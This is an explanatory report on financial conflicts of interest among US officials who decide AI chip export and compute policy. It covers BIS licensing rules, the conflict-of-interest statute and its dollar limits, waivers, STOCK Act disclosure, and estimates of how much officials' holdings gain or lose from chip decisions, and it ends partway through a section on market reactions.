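# Financial conflicts of interest among officials who set AI chip and compute policy

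## Who decides chip and compute policy, and what a financial conflict is

Governments decide which AI chips companies may sell abroad, where developers may build data centres and how much computing power a foreign customer may rent. These decisions make some companies more valuable and others less, and the officials who make them own shares, funds and businesses like other people. An official has a financial conflict of interest when their decision could change the value of something they or their close family own, even if they don't act on that interest. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, whose companies design the leading chips and whose government therefore has the most to decide.

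### AI chips and the reasons for controlling them

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run AI models. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output improves, and nearly all of that work is multiplying large tables of numbers. An AI chip does thousands of calculations at once, where an ordinary processor does a few, and very fast memory beside the chip supplies the data. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs most AI chips, including the H20, the H200 and the newer Blackwell generation. AMD, a smaller American rival, sells the MI325X.

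Computing power, or "compute", is one of the main limits on how capable a model can become. Chips are physical objects made by a handful of companies, so a government can count them and stop them at a border more easily than it can software or ideas. American controls on AI chips began on 7 October 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Morrison Foerster's notice *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls since then as a fitful but steady effort to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute for the most advanced models, which have both military and civilian uses.

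Supporters of chip exports have a reasonable case that sales abroad keep foreign customers on American technology and help fund the next generation of chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, argued in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that selling the H200 to China under conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". People with no shares at stake argue for both looser and tighter controls. Conflicts are hard to detect because nearly every decision to loosen or tighten controls has a public justification, and an outsider cannot infer a private motive from the decision alone.

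### How Washington makes a chip decision

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The act lets the executive branch list sensitive goods and require a licence to export them. The Commerce Department uses that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rules set which chips need a licence for which destinations and how officials judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse a licence unless the exporter can make the case for approval, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open. The choice of standard can determine whether a company has a Chinese market at all. In January 2026 BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It expected the change to bring about 100 more licence applications a year (*Revision to License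 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026), since companies are more likely to apply when they have a better chance of approval.

To ship H200s to China under that rule, an exporter must certify, among other things, that the sales will not delay American customers' orders and that it will ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. "BIS and reviewing agencies" then decide. Under a 1995 executive order, the reviewing agencies are the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. If they disagree with BIS, the application can go to a committee of officials, then a panel of assistant secretaries, then a cabinet-level board, and finally the President. Officials in four departments may therefore know about a large sale before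 the seller's shareholders do.

In practice, the big decisions of the past year started at the top of the government. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved customers in China could buy the H200, and BIS issued the rule that put this into effect five weeks later. BIS also published the November 2026 rule on remote access to chips under its own legal authority, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Checking only the holdings of Commerce Department officials would therefore have missed the people who wrote that rule.

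White House advisers raise the same difficulty. They don't sign licences, but they can shape the policy that departments carry out. Some serve as special government employees, temporary officials who may keep outside work and are subject to lighter rules.

Wang (2026) reports in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole* that the November rule gives Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, wide discretion over which buyers warrant extra safeguards. Such discretion is more exposed to conflicts of interest than a general rule because it can help one company without helping its competitor.

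Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to publish a draft and wait for comments. The January rule took effect two days after BIS released it. The November rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, but it was already in force when the comment period opened. For weeks before a rule is released, a small group of people may have information that investors would pay for.

Congress can change the law and question officials and companies. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Nvidia about its compliance with export rules (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations*, 2026). The full committee heard from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December, when several chip bills were close to a vote. The bills would give lawmakers more oversight of chip exports, require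 location trackers on some chips and restrict China's access to chipmaking equipment, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that Congress could attach them to the annual defence bill, and that the President would have to sign it because he wants the military spending in it.

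### Other levers of compute policy

Export control is only part of compute policy. Local boards and state utility regulators help decide whether a data centre gets land and electricity, and federal agencies decide whether a developer can build on federal land. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave the Commerce Department $39 billion to grant to chip factories. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the time of the January rule. The government is also a large customer. In January 2026 the Air Force awarded Microsoft a $170 million cloud contract, one of many public purchases that Senator Warren's office (2026) lists in a letter from several senators to President Trump.

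Rules also contain numerical thresholds that determine which chips or data centres they cover. The January rule made chips eligible for case-by-case review if their "total processing performance" (TPP) was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. On the makers' published specifications, Nvidia's H200 scores a little under 16,000 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900. A limit of 20,000 would have excluded AMD's chip but not Nvidia's. The choice of a technical threshold can therefore favour one listed company over another, and very few people outside the industry would notice.

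### The main chip decisions

Policy has changed direction several times, and the dates matter for any comparison with officials' trades.

- October 2022: BIS issued the first controls on AI chips for China.
- January 2025: in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers. In May, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce it.
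- April 2025: the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia had designed that chip to fit under the earlier limits.
- July and August 2025: the government reversed course. Nvidia said in July that officials had assured it of licences, and in August the President confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from these sales.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that the H200 could go to approved customers in China. The price was a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' notices.
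- 13 January 2026: BIS released the rule that moved the H200, the MI325X and weaker chips to case-by-case review. It took effect on 15 January.
- 10 February 2026: Vice President JD Vance announced approval for the sale of a further 41,000 advanced Nvidia chips to a data-centre project in Armenia.
- 31 May 2026: in guidance to exporters, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that they still needed licences to supply companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips were going.
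- 19 November 2026: the rule on remote access took effect.

As of early December 2026, China can buy the H200 only with a licence, decided case by case, and applications for stronger chips such as Blackwell face a presumption of denial. The November rule covers renting chips, which had been a way around these limits. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP (the output of roughly 760 H200s) to companies from China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers, and it formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

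McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include all three in the defence bill. A statutory ban would move one valuable decision, whether to allow these sales, from the President and the Commerce Secretary to members of Congress, who also own shares.

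### Three harms

People who worry about officials' investments tend to run several complaints together, and the complaints call for different remedies.

One problem is trading on confidential information. Suppose an official at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns on Monday that the bureau will loosen the rule for a certain chip on Thursday, and buys the chipmaker's shares on Tuesday. Even if the new rule is excellent policy, the trade harms the investors who sold at Tuesday's price without knowing what the official knew.

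An official can favour their own holdings without making a trade. Suppose an official has owned the same shares for ten years, never sells, and approves a licence that raises their price. The official has not traded on secret information, but if the shares influenced the decision, the public gets a worse policy. The bias could favour restricting chip sales as easily as allowing them, because an investor in an American cloud company may gain when chips stay at home and become easier to get. The official need not be aware of the bias. A ban on trading would not prevent this kind of conflict, and the obvious remedies are divestment (selling the asset) and recusal (standing aside from the decision).

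An official's financial holdings can damage public trust even when nobody has traded on confidential information or changed a decision for personal gain, because outsiders can see the holdings and the decision but not the reasoning behind it. This matters more for chips than for many other subjects, because American controls work better when allied governments adopt similar ones, and an ally that suspects American officials of private motives has less reason to accept the cost.

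The senators who wrote to the President in August 2026 made much the same distinctions. They treated using government knowledge to invest and making decisions that raise the value of a portfolio as separate questions, and they cited the mere appearance of a conflict as a reason to stop members of Congress from trading individual shares.

### Conflict and corruption

A conflict of interest is a situation a person is in, while corruption is an act, such as taking a payment for a decision or knowingly using public office for private gain. An honest official can have a serious conflict, which may have come through inheritance or marriage. Officials can also be corrupt without owning anything that would show up as a conflict beforehand, if the reward comes later and in cash.

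Conflicts of interest and corruption also require different proof. A conflict can be established from what an official owns and what the official decides, both of which may be on the public record. Proving corruption requires evidence of an exchange or of intent. If an official's account buys Nvidia shares a week before a favourable rule is issued, the official may have acted on inside knowledge, but the timing could also be a coincidence, or a hired manager may have bought the same shares for every client. The timing justifies an inquiry but is not enough to prove corruption.

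Rules on conflicts exist because intent is hard to prove. The January rule, for example, bars laboratories that test chips for export from having a financial interest in any party to the sale. BIS removed the temptation to falsify results without waiting to find a laboratory that had done so.

The fees on H20 and H200 sales give the government a financial reason to approve exports, and critics may fairly ask whether revenue should weigh against security. But because the money is public, it creates no personal conflict for an official unless that official also stands to gain.

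### The kinds of interest

Listed shares are the easiest financial interest to identify. They have a daily price, an official can sell them in minutes, and American officials report them on disclosure forms, though only in broad ranges of value. Shares in Nvidia or AMD are the clearest example. Cloud companies, chip manufacturers and electricity suppliers also gain or lose from compute policy, and a broad index fund holds small stakes in all these companies.

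Venture stakes, meaning shares in young private companies, are harder to judge. They have no market price, and selling them quickly may be impossible or mean a heavy loss. An official who used to run an investment fund may also be entitled to a share of the fund's future profits, which may come from little-known companies whose main expense is compute.

The asset that creates a conflict may belong to a relative of the official. A son or daughter may run a company that builds data centres, or a brokerage whose clients trade on technology policy. Some conflict rules cover no relatives beyond the spouse and minor children, so adult children can do business in the field where the official sets policy.

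Foreign investors in an official's business have aims of their own. A foreign state fund can buy into the business while its government is asking Washington for chips, and can later invest more or withdraw its money. Both sides can understand the connection without anyone mentioning chips. Owning Nvidia shares is different, because the share price responds to a chip decision whoever made it, and no one at Nvidia chooses to reward a particular shareholder. Of all the interests an official can own, a business with a foreign state investor comes closest to an exchange of favours. Outsiders may learn nothing from the price of the fund's stake, because the two sides set it in private.

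The hope of a future job is not an asset, and strictly it is not a financial conflict until there is an offer or a negotiation, but it can be worth more than a share portfolio. An official at BIS who expects to work for a chipmaker or its law firm in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with that employer now. No disclosure form has a place to report this expectation.

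## What United States law requires of each official

The rules on financial interests depend on the office an official holds. Most executive branch employees, including everyone who handles licences at BIS, risk prosecution if they work on a matter that affects their own finances. This prohibition does not apply to the President, the Vice President or members of Congress. They must disclose what they own and obey insider-trading law, but they may keep shares in Nvidia while making decisions about the company.

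### The criminal conflict statute

Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part "personally and substantially" in a "particular matter" if they know that they, or certain people close to them, have a financial interest in it. Prosecutors don't have to show that the decision was bad or that the official profited. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years for a wilful violation.

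The Office of Government Ethics (OGE), which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, explains these terms in part 2640 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009). Officials participate personally if they are directly involved, which includes actively supervising a subordinate who does the work. Their participation is substantial if it is significant to the matter, even if it does not settle the outcome. In one of OGE's examples, a personnel specialist owns $20,000 of shares in a company that her agency is investigating, and tells the investigators how many staff they may hire. Her participation is not substantial because her role is too peripheral. However, a single approval at a critical step can count, as can a recommendation or advice. Section 208 therefore covers a Defense Department official who reviews Nvidia's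 licence application, and a White House adviser who recommends approval without signing anything.

A "particular matter" focuses on specific people or companies, or on a small and identifiable class of them. A regulation for meat-packing plants is a particular matter, while a safety rule for every employer in the country is not. In foreign policy, OGE considers a decision on how to respond to the invasion of an ally too broad to count, but a decision to seize a particular oil field does count. By analogy, a debate about how the United States should compete with China in AI would probably fall outside section 208, and a decision about the H200 would fall inside it. An official with a large holding could therefore help set general policy and then recuse themselves from the specific decision that follows.

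The matter must also have a "direct and predictable effect" on the financial interest. This requires a close causal link and a real possibility of gain or loss of any amount. An effect does not count if it depends on speculative events or comes only through the general economy. Nvidia's licence plainly affects Nvidia's shares. The November 2026 rule on remote access directly affects a cloud company that rents chips to Chinese customers, but its effect on the supplier of electricity to that company's data centres is probably too remote.

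An official must count the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a general partner, and any organisation that the official serves as an officer, director, trustee or employee. A prospective employer's interests also count, but only once the official is negotiating with the employer or has an arrangement for employment.

Adult children, parents and siblings are not on the list, but a separate rule on impartiality partly covers them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2015 Summary of Ethics Rules*, written for BIS staff, says that employees need special authorisation to work on a matter in which a close relative is a party or represents one. Breaking that rule can bring discipline but is not a crime. The rule applies only to matters with named parties, so a BIS official whose adult son runs a data-centre company would need authorisation to work on the company's licence application, but could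 help to write a rule that benefits every data-centre company.

An official recuses by not taking part. They should tell whoever assigned the work, but they usually don't have to put anything in writing, so outsiders often can't check whether they recused. An official can also end the conflict by selling the asset.

### Why a licence and an industry rule have different limits

OGE exempts some interests that it considers too small or too remote to influence an official. The limits for listed securities apply to the combined holdings of the official, their spouse and their minor children.

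| Asset | Decision about named companies, such as a licence | Rule for a whole class of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed shares and bonds | Up to $15,000 in the companies that are parties; up to $25,000 in all affected companies if some are not parties | Up to $25,000 in any one company and $50,000 in all affected companies |
| Funds that concentrate on one sector | Up to $50,000 in all funds for that sector | The same |
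| Diversified funds | No limit | No limit |
| Private companies, partnerships, stock options | No exemption for small holdings | No exemption for small holdings |

The share limits are higher for general rules because a rule affects many companies, so an official who uses one to favour a company they hold shares in helps its competitors too. A licence can deliver the whole benefit to one company. Lower limits for rules would also make it hard for an agency to staff its rule-writing, because a few shares in any affected company could disqualify an expert.

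The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example very close to chip policy. In it, a Commerce Department employee is helping draft an export regulation for portable computers and owns $17,000 of shares in one manufacturer and $20,000 in another. She may keep working on the regulation because neither holding exceeds $25,000 and they total less than $50,000.

This reasoning suits portable computers better than AI chips, which have far fewer makers. Nvidia dominates the market, so a rule that names no company can still work much like a licence for Nvidia, yet it gets the more generous limit. The January 2026 rule also shows how a small change in a performance threshold can separate Nvidia's product from AMD's.

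The U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) set the $15,000 limit, up from $5,000, and created the exemption for sector funds. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Conflicts of Interest and Disqualifications* (2019) uses the same dollar limits, and the Office's list of rules issued between February 2023 and March 2026 includes no change to them. The limits don't rise with inflation or share prices. Nvidia's shares rose more than tenfold between the first AI chip controls in October 2022 and late 2025, so an official who owned $2,000 of them at the start would have passed $15,000 without buying more. Once the official knows this, they must recuse from matters in which Nvidia is a party, sell the excess or obtain a waiver.

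The rules treat sector funds and diversified funds differently, with some odd results. A semiconductor fund is a sector fund, so the $50,000 limit applies. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is diversified, and an official may own any amount of it. Nvidia made up roughly 7% of that index in late 2025, so $1 million in the fund included about $70,000 of Nvidia. The fund's owner could work on Nvidia's licence, while a colleague who owned $16,000 of Nvidia shares directly could not. The exemption still makes sense for most people, since a decision that helps one company in the index may hurt another, but it is less convincing when one company makes up so much of the index.

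Small stakes in private companies are not exempt. An official with $1,000 in an AI start-up must stay out of any matter that directly affects the company, unless they have a waiver.

### Waivers

An official whose holding exceeds the limits can ask for a waiver under section 208(b)(1). They must first disclose the interest in full. The person responsible for appointing them must then find in writing, before the official starts work on the matter, that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise their work for the government. The finding can rest on factors such as the type of asset, its value, the sensitivity of the matter and how much discretion the official has, but not on the official's good character.

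The appointing official may also compare the holding with the person's total wealth. This makes some sense, because a sum that would tempt one person may mean little to another, but it favours the rich. If a $2 million stake is acceptable because it is 1% of a $200 million fortune, an official with $500,000 could keep only $5,000. The White House relied on this comparison in a waiver for David Sacks, its adviser on AI and crypto, according to a letter from Senator Warren that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published.

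Members of federal advisory committees who are special government employees can get a different waiver, under section 208(b)(3). The appointing official must certify that the government's need for the person's services outweighs the potential conflict. The waiver can therefore cover a substantial interest if the person's expertise is valuable enough.

Agencies should consult OGE "when practicable" before granting either kind of waiver and must send it a copy afterwards, but OGE cannot veto the waiver. Anyone can ask the agency for a copy, though the agency may remove information exempt from release under freedom-of-information law. The Campaign Legal Center (2025), a watchdog group, reported in July 2025 that OGE had recorded about 155 waivers since the start of the Trump administration. The total alone is not evidence of abuse, since a waiver may concern a trivial holding, and a reader has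 to obtain each document to find out.

### Special government employees

A special government employee may serve for up to 130 days in any 365-day period, with or without pay. Section 208, including its dollar limits, applies to these temporary officials. Other rules are less strict for them. Section 209, for example, forbids regular officials to take a salary from an outside employer for their government work, but exempts special government employees.

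Those who serve on advisory committees may also work on general rules that affect their outside employer, as long as the rules have no special effect on that employer. For example, an engineer from a chipmaker could advise on a standard for all chipmakers. The exemption covers the engineer's job but not any shares in the employer, which count towards the usual limits.

The public sees little of what these officials own. Special government employees filed about 200 public disclosure reports in 2023 and about 30,000 confidential ones, according to *Federal Financial Disclosure Program*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

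Some outside advisers are not government employees. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *2012 Summary of Ethics Rules for Special Government Employees* (2012) notes that most federal ethics rules do not apply to contractors or to people who sit on advisory committees as "representatives". A chip company's representative on such a committee is there to speak for the industry, so the interest is known, but no one is required to check how large it is.

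### The President, the Vice President and Congress

Section 202 of Title 18 excludes the President, the Vice President, members of Congress and federal judges from the "officers" and "employees" to whom section 208 applies. Congress added this exclusion in 1989. In 1974, after President Ford nominated Nelson Rockefeller, an heir to an oil fortune, as Vice President, the Justice Department had already concluded that section 208 did not apply to the President or Vice President. The department was concerned that a duty to recuse could prevent a President from carrying out functions that the Constitution assigns to the office.

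Recusal would also be difficult in practice for a President, because nearly everything a President does affects some company and no equal can take over the decision. The President could hand a decision on a chip licence to the Commerce Secretary, but the President can dismiss the Secretary.

These are good arguments against compulsory recusal but much weaker ones against compulsory divestment, because a President who has sold the shares can still make every decision. In January 2017 Walter Shaub, then the director of OGE, urged President-elect Trump to sell his businesses and argued that a President can have a conflict even though the statute does not apply. Opponents can reply that a duty to sell would deter business owners from running and would in effect add to the Constitution's qualifications for the presidency. The courts have not settled whether Congress could impose such a duty. The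 President's exclusion from the statute matters a great deal for chip policy because he personally announced the decision to allow H200 exports to China.

The Constitution also restricts emoluments, an old word for payments and other benefits, in two clauses. The foreign clause forbids federal officeholders to accept any gift or emolument from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. The domestic clause forbids the President to receive any emolument from the federal government or a state beyond the official salary. Lawyers disagree about whether ordinary business profits count. Three lawsuits during President Trump's first term ended without a final ruling on that question, two of them because he had left office. Neither clause has much to do with ordinary Nvidia shares, because Nvidia is not a government. A foreign state fund that invests in an official's business is a more serious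 problem. Emoluments are the Justice Department's responsibility rather than OGE's, according to the agency's own profile (U.S. Office of Government Ethics, 2024).

The main argument against recusal by members of Congress is that it takes a vote away from the people they represent. Legislators often share their constituents' interests, and few voters in a farming state would want their senator to abstain on a farm bill. The Constitution also lets each chamber discipline its own members and protects their votes and speeches from prosecution.

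The farming argument doesn't apply well to a senator who owns Nvidia shares and votes on the AI Overwatch Act, because that financial interest has little to do with representing a state. Senate rules forbid members to promote legislation whose principal purpose is to benefit only their own finances, or those of a small class to which they belong. But an export bill has a national-security purpose, so the rule is unlikely to stop a senator from promoting one.

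### The STOCK Act

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge Act of 2012, or STOCK Act, covers all three branches of government. It confirms that members of Congress, their staff and federal officials have a duty of trust that makes them subject to insider-trading law. They may not trade on important nonpublic information they learned through their position. Buying a chipmaker's shares on advance knowledge of a BIS rule is therefore illegal. The act does not forbid officials from owning the shares or trading them on public information.

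The act also requires the President, the Vice President, members of Congress, senior congressional staff and senior executive branch officials to report trades promptly. They must file a periodic transaction report for any purchase or sale of shares, bonds or certain other securities worth more than $1,000, including trades by a spouse or dependent child. Mutual funds are generally exempt. Executive branch officials filed almost 20,000 of these reports in 2023, according to GAO.

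The official must file the report within 30 days of learning of the trade and within 45 days of the trade itself. Both limits matter when someone else manages the account. Suppose a manager bought Nvidia shares for an official on 1 December 2025, a week before President Trump's H200 announcement, and told the official on 16 December. A report filed on 15 January 2026, when the new export rule was taking effect, would still have been on time.

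A report more than 30 days overdue incurs a $200 fee, which the ethics office can waive. The fee is the same for a $1,001 trade and a $5 million trade, so it is negligible for a large investor. Deliberately failing to file, or filing false information, can bring heavier civil or criminal penalties.

### Who enforces the rules

The Office of Government Ethics (OGE) writes the executive branch's ethics rules, trains ethics officials and reviews how agencies apply the rules. It also examines nominees' finances before the Senate votes and, according to the Congressional Research Service, proposes remedies for the conflicts it finds. More than 140 agencies run their own ethics programmes. Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside agencies, investigate possible crimes, but only the Justice Department can prosecute them. The House and Senate ethics committees oversee members of Congress, and the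 Securities and Exchange Commission and the Justice Department enforce insider-trading law.

Prosecutions under section 208 are rare. TRAC's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from a research group that collects federal enforcement records, showed two in the 2026 fiscal year. Low numbers could mean either that officials comply or that nobody catches those who don't.

In February 2025 President Trump dismissed OGE's director, David Huitema, whom the Senate had confirmed for a five-year term a few months earlier. Senator Warren wrote in a May 2025 letter that this was the first time a President had fired a Senate-confirmed OGE director. By then the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US Trade Representative and so belonged to the administration whose ethics he was supervising. OGE's legal powers did not change, but they had always been mostly advisory. Much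 of the office's influence therefore came from its independence, which is weaker when a director can be fired for an unwelcome opinion.

The U.S. Office of Government Ethics has continued its routine supervision. Its *Ethics Program Review* (2026) examined how the Commerce Department ran its ethics programme in 2025. Officials filed 93% of the 118 public reports in the sample on time, but only 27 of 40 new employees who file confidentially did so. The department's ethics office had three changes of senior leadership in five months, and staff departures added to its workload. These figures don't show how many conflicts the reviewers caught or missed, but a late first report can leave a new employee working for weeks before anyone checks their investments.

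### Four officials with $20,000 of Nvidia shares

Suppose four officials each own $20,000 of Nvidia shares. Neither they nor their families have other chip investments, and none of the officials has a waiver. Nvidia applies for a licence to sell H200s to a Chinese customer, and later the government drafts a general rule on AI chip exports.

| Owner of the shares | Nvidia's licence | General chip rule |
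|---|---|---|
| BIS licensing officer | Must recuse, sell at least $5,000 of the shares or get a waiver | May help to write it |
| Special government employee | Same as the licensing officer | May help to write it |
| Senator | No formal role, but may press BIS for or against approval | May vote on a bill that changes it |
| President | May direct the decision | May direct the decision |

Whether the licensing officer may handle an application depends on who applies. If AMD asks for a licence to sell to the same customer, Nvidia may lose business but is not a party, so the limit on the officer's Nvidia shares is $25,000 and the officer may handle the application. If Nvidia's share price then rises by more than 25%, the shares will exceed that limit, and the officer must not work on AMD's application or the general rule.

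Disclosure requirements also differ. A licensing officer below the senior grades usually files a confidential report. GAO notes that confidential filers don't have to state the value of their shares, so the ethics office must ask for the amount before it can apply the dollar limits. The senator and the President must publicly report the holding as worth between $15,001 and $50,000. Senior BIS officials use the same ranges in their public reports. Because the $25,000 limit falls within the $15,001 to $50,000 range, the public cannot tell from the form whether an official who reports Nvidia shares in that range may lawfully work on the chip rule.

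## How a personal holding could affect a chip decision, and how much money is at stake

An official's Nvidia shares affect chip policy only if they change something the official does. This can happen without a bribe or a secret trade, and sometimes without the official noticing. The amount at stake varies widely. A decision that moves Nvidia's share price by 5% changes the value of a $500,000 holding in the company by $25,000, and the value of $500,000 in a broad index fund by less than a tenth of that.

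### How a holding can reach a decision

Most obviously, an official could approve a licence because it will raise the price of shares they own. Few people would risk prosecution and their career for a few thousand dollars, but an official might be more willing to do it if they own tens of millions of dollars of shares or if section 208 does not cover them.

Honest officials can be biased without knowing it. Chip decisions depend on questions that nobody can answer with confidence, such as how soon Chinese companies will make comparable chips. An official who would lose money if BIS refused a licence may scrutinise an estimate that supports approval less closely and find it more convincing. Psychologists have produced this kind of self-serving judgement in laboratory experiments.

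A holding can also influence which problems officials take up. For years Chinese companies could use foreign data centres to rent chips that American rules stopped them from buying. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to close this gap and that the House passed it. BIS issued its own rule only in November 2026, and the rentals continued in the meantime. There is no public evidence that anyone held the rule back for private gain, and a workable rule takes time to write. But an official who wanted to protect a holding could have kept the subject off the agenda, and outsiders would have had no decision to question.

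Delaying a single licence can be just as valuable. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its latest quarter before it stopped shipping them. Leaving licence applications for chips like these undecided for three months could cost Nvidia a quarter's sales of them and benefit anyone who owns shares in a competitor.

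Officials have similar choices in enforcement. BIS cannot investigate every suspicious shipment, so officials decide which exporters to pursue. They also decide whether a violation ends in a warning or a fine. An official can treat a company they have a stake in leniently without signing anything in its favour.

Companies may also seek out officials who own their shares. Senior officials' disclosure forms are public, so a chipmaker's lobbyists can find out which officials are shareholders, ask them for meetings and supply them with arguments. The company doesn't have to offer anything improper, because these officials already profit when it does well.

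### Where officials have the most discretion

A private interest has the most room to influence a decision when officials review licence applications case by case. They weigh facts about one buyer, usually in confidence, and outsiders rarely have a similar case for comparison. Exceptions and enforcement decisions raise the same problem, as does the Commerce Secretary's power under the November rule to decide which buyers need extra safeguards.

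At the other extreme, a ban written into law leaves a licensing officer nothing to decide. A published threshold leaves almost nothing, since the officer only has to check whether a chip's total processing performance is below 21,000. But the people who chose 21,000 had plenty of discretion, so a conflict of interest among them can matter more than one among the officials who apply the rule.

BIS also keeps lists of foreign companies it considers risky, which *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, describes (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024). American companies need a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on the Entity List, and BIS usually presumes that it will refuse. Officials therefore have much more discretion over whether to list a company than over later sales to it. The Unverified List covers buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm.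 If BIS can't complete its check on a buyer within 60 days, it starts moving that buyer to the stricter Entity List, which makes it harder for an official to help a company by doing nothing.

### Calculating the stake

A simple formula gives the amount an official stands to gain or lose:

**change in wealth = value held × share of it exposed to the firm × price change caused by the decision**

If an official owns $500,000 of Nvidia shares directly, a 5% rise in the share price adds $25,000. If the same $500,000 is in an index fund with 8% of its money in Nvidia, only $40,000 is exposed to Nvidia's share price, and the same rise adds $2,000.

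The 8% figure is slightly too high for the S&P 500 today. US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) listed Nvidia at 7.78% of the index on 7 May, when a share cost $215.20. By 12 November the price had fallen to $166.19, which would put Nvidia at about 6% if the rest of the index had stayed level.

| $500,000 held in | Share in Nvidia | Gain if Nvidia rises 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia shares | 100% | $25,000 |
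| A semiconductor fund (June 2026) | about 17.5% | about $4,400 |
| An S&P 500 fund (May 2026) | 7.78% | $1,945 |
| An S&P 500 fund (estimate for mid-November 2026) | about 6% | about $1,500 |

The price change in the formula is harder to estimate than the other two numbers. It should be the difference between the share price if the official approves and the price if the official refuses, but the market's reaction on the day usually shows only part of that difference. Suppose Nvidia would be worth 8% more with a licence than without it, and investors already think approval is 75% likely. The share price then already includes three-quarters of the benefit, so approval adds 2% and refusal takes away 6%. A later study of the approval would find a 2% rise, but the official's decision made a difference of 8%, which is $40,000 on a $500,000 holding.

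Most officials don't control the whole decision, so their expected gain is even smaller. If an adviser's recommendation raises the chance of approval by 20 percentage points, the adviser's expected gain is a fifth of $40,000, or $8,000.

### Index funds and Nvidia's weight

Officials may own any amount of a diversified fund, and a large holding can include a substantial stake in Nvidia. With Nvidia at 6% of the index, someone with $50 million in index funds would gain $150,000 from a 5% rise in Nvidia's share price.

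Even so, a broad fund gives its owner little reason to favour Nvidia. The 5% rise adds only 0.3% to the fund, and competitors in the same fund may lose what Nvidia gains. The week of 9 November 2026, when Nvidia lost its chief executive to a scandal, was a good test. Nvidia's shares fell 12.7% that week while the S&P 500 rose 2.5% (Ro, 2026, *Glad I've been diversified*).

Diversification protects less well against decisions that affect the whole AI industry. On 5 November 2026, after Democrats swept the midterm elections, investors worried about more regulation of AI and data centres. Nvidia fell 5.23% that morning, and Mauck (2026) calculated in *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund* that this took about 0.4 percentage points off a large S&P 500 fund. The fund fell 1.81% in total. A $500,000 holding would have lost about $9,000, of which Nvidia accounted for only about $2,000.

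The semiconductor fund that Mauck examined fell 7.04% that morning, more than Nvidia. An official who had sold Nvidia shares and bought this fund to avoid a conflict would have lost more than if they had kept the shares. The federal exemption nevertheless has a higher limit for such funds than for shares of a company that applies for a licence.

Broad funds pose almost no risk when an official decides on one company's licence, but more when the official helps set policy for all AI chips. Even then, millions of other savers share the official's interest. The case for making officials sell these funds is weak unless the sums are very large.

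### How far chip decisions move prices

Nvidia's shareholders have repeatedly lost several percent in a day when export controls tightened. At the start of September 2022, Nvidia's stock fell 7.6% and AMD's fell 3% after the US government warned both companies to curb some sales to China and Russia, according to Fierce Sensors' *Export rule clobbers Nvidia, AMD stock in US-China tension*. AMD had said it expected no material effect, which may explain why its stock fell less.

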